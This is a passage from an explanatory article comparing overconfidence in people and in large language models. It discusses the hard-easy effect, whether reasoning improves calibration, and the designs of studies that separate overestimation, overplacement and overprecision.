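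Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but confidence is only an imperfect signal of accuracy, so it falls by less. This describes the pattern well without assuming that weak performers are especially bad at judging themselves, but it doesn't explain why confidence tracks accuracy so much better in some models than in others. The researchers suggest that reasoning may help models as reflection helps people, but the reasoning models in their study were also mostly newer. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites contrary evidence from Lacombe and colleagues, who found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. Ghosh and Panday's study can't show whether reasoning helps, because all their models reasoned before answering.

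### A comparison of people and models on all three kinds of overconfidence

These studies measure confidence in single answers, which doesn't separate overestimation from overprecision and doesn't measure overplacement. Xu and colleagues tried to measure overplacement by subtracting a model's overconfidence about itself from its overconfidence about other people. But the "other people" were personas that the model played, so there were no real scores to compare the estimates with.

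The psychologist Don Moore, who helped separate the three kinds of overconfidence and co-authored the May 2026 study, has designed a more direct comparison, *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*. According to its page on the Social Science Prediction Platform, people and models both guess how others answered a survey, as contestants do on the television quiz *Family Feud*. They then estimate their own performance and that of others, which measures overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. The platform invited forecasts of the results until 30 November 2026.

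If models respond to hard tasks as the people in Moore and Healy's studies did, a model could seem overconfident when it estimates its score and underconfident when it estimates its rank on the same questions. An average over all the models would answer Moore's question about whether people or models are more overconfident, but testing the inter-participant version would also require separate results for each model, from weak to strong.
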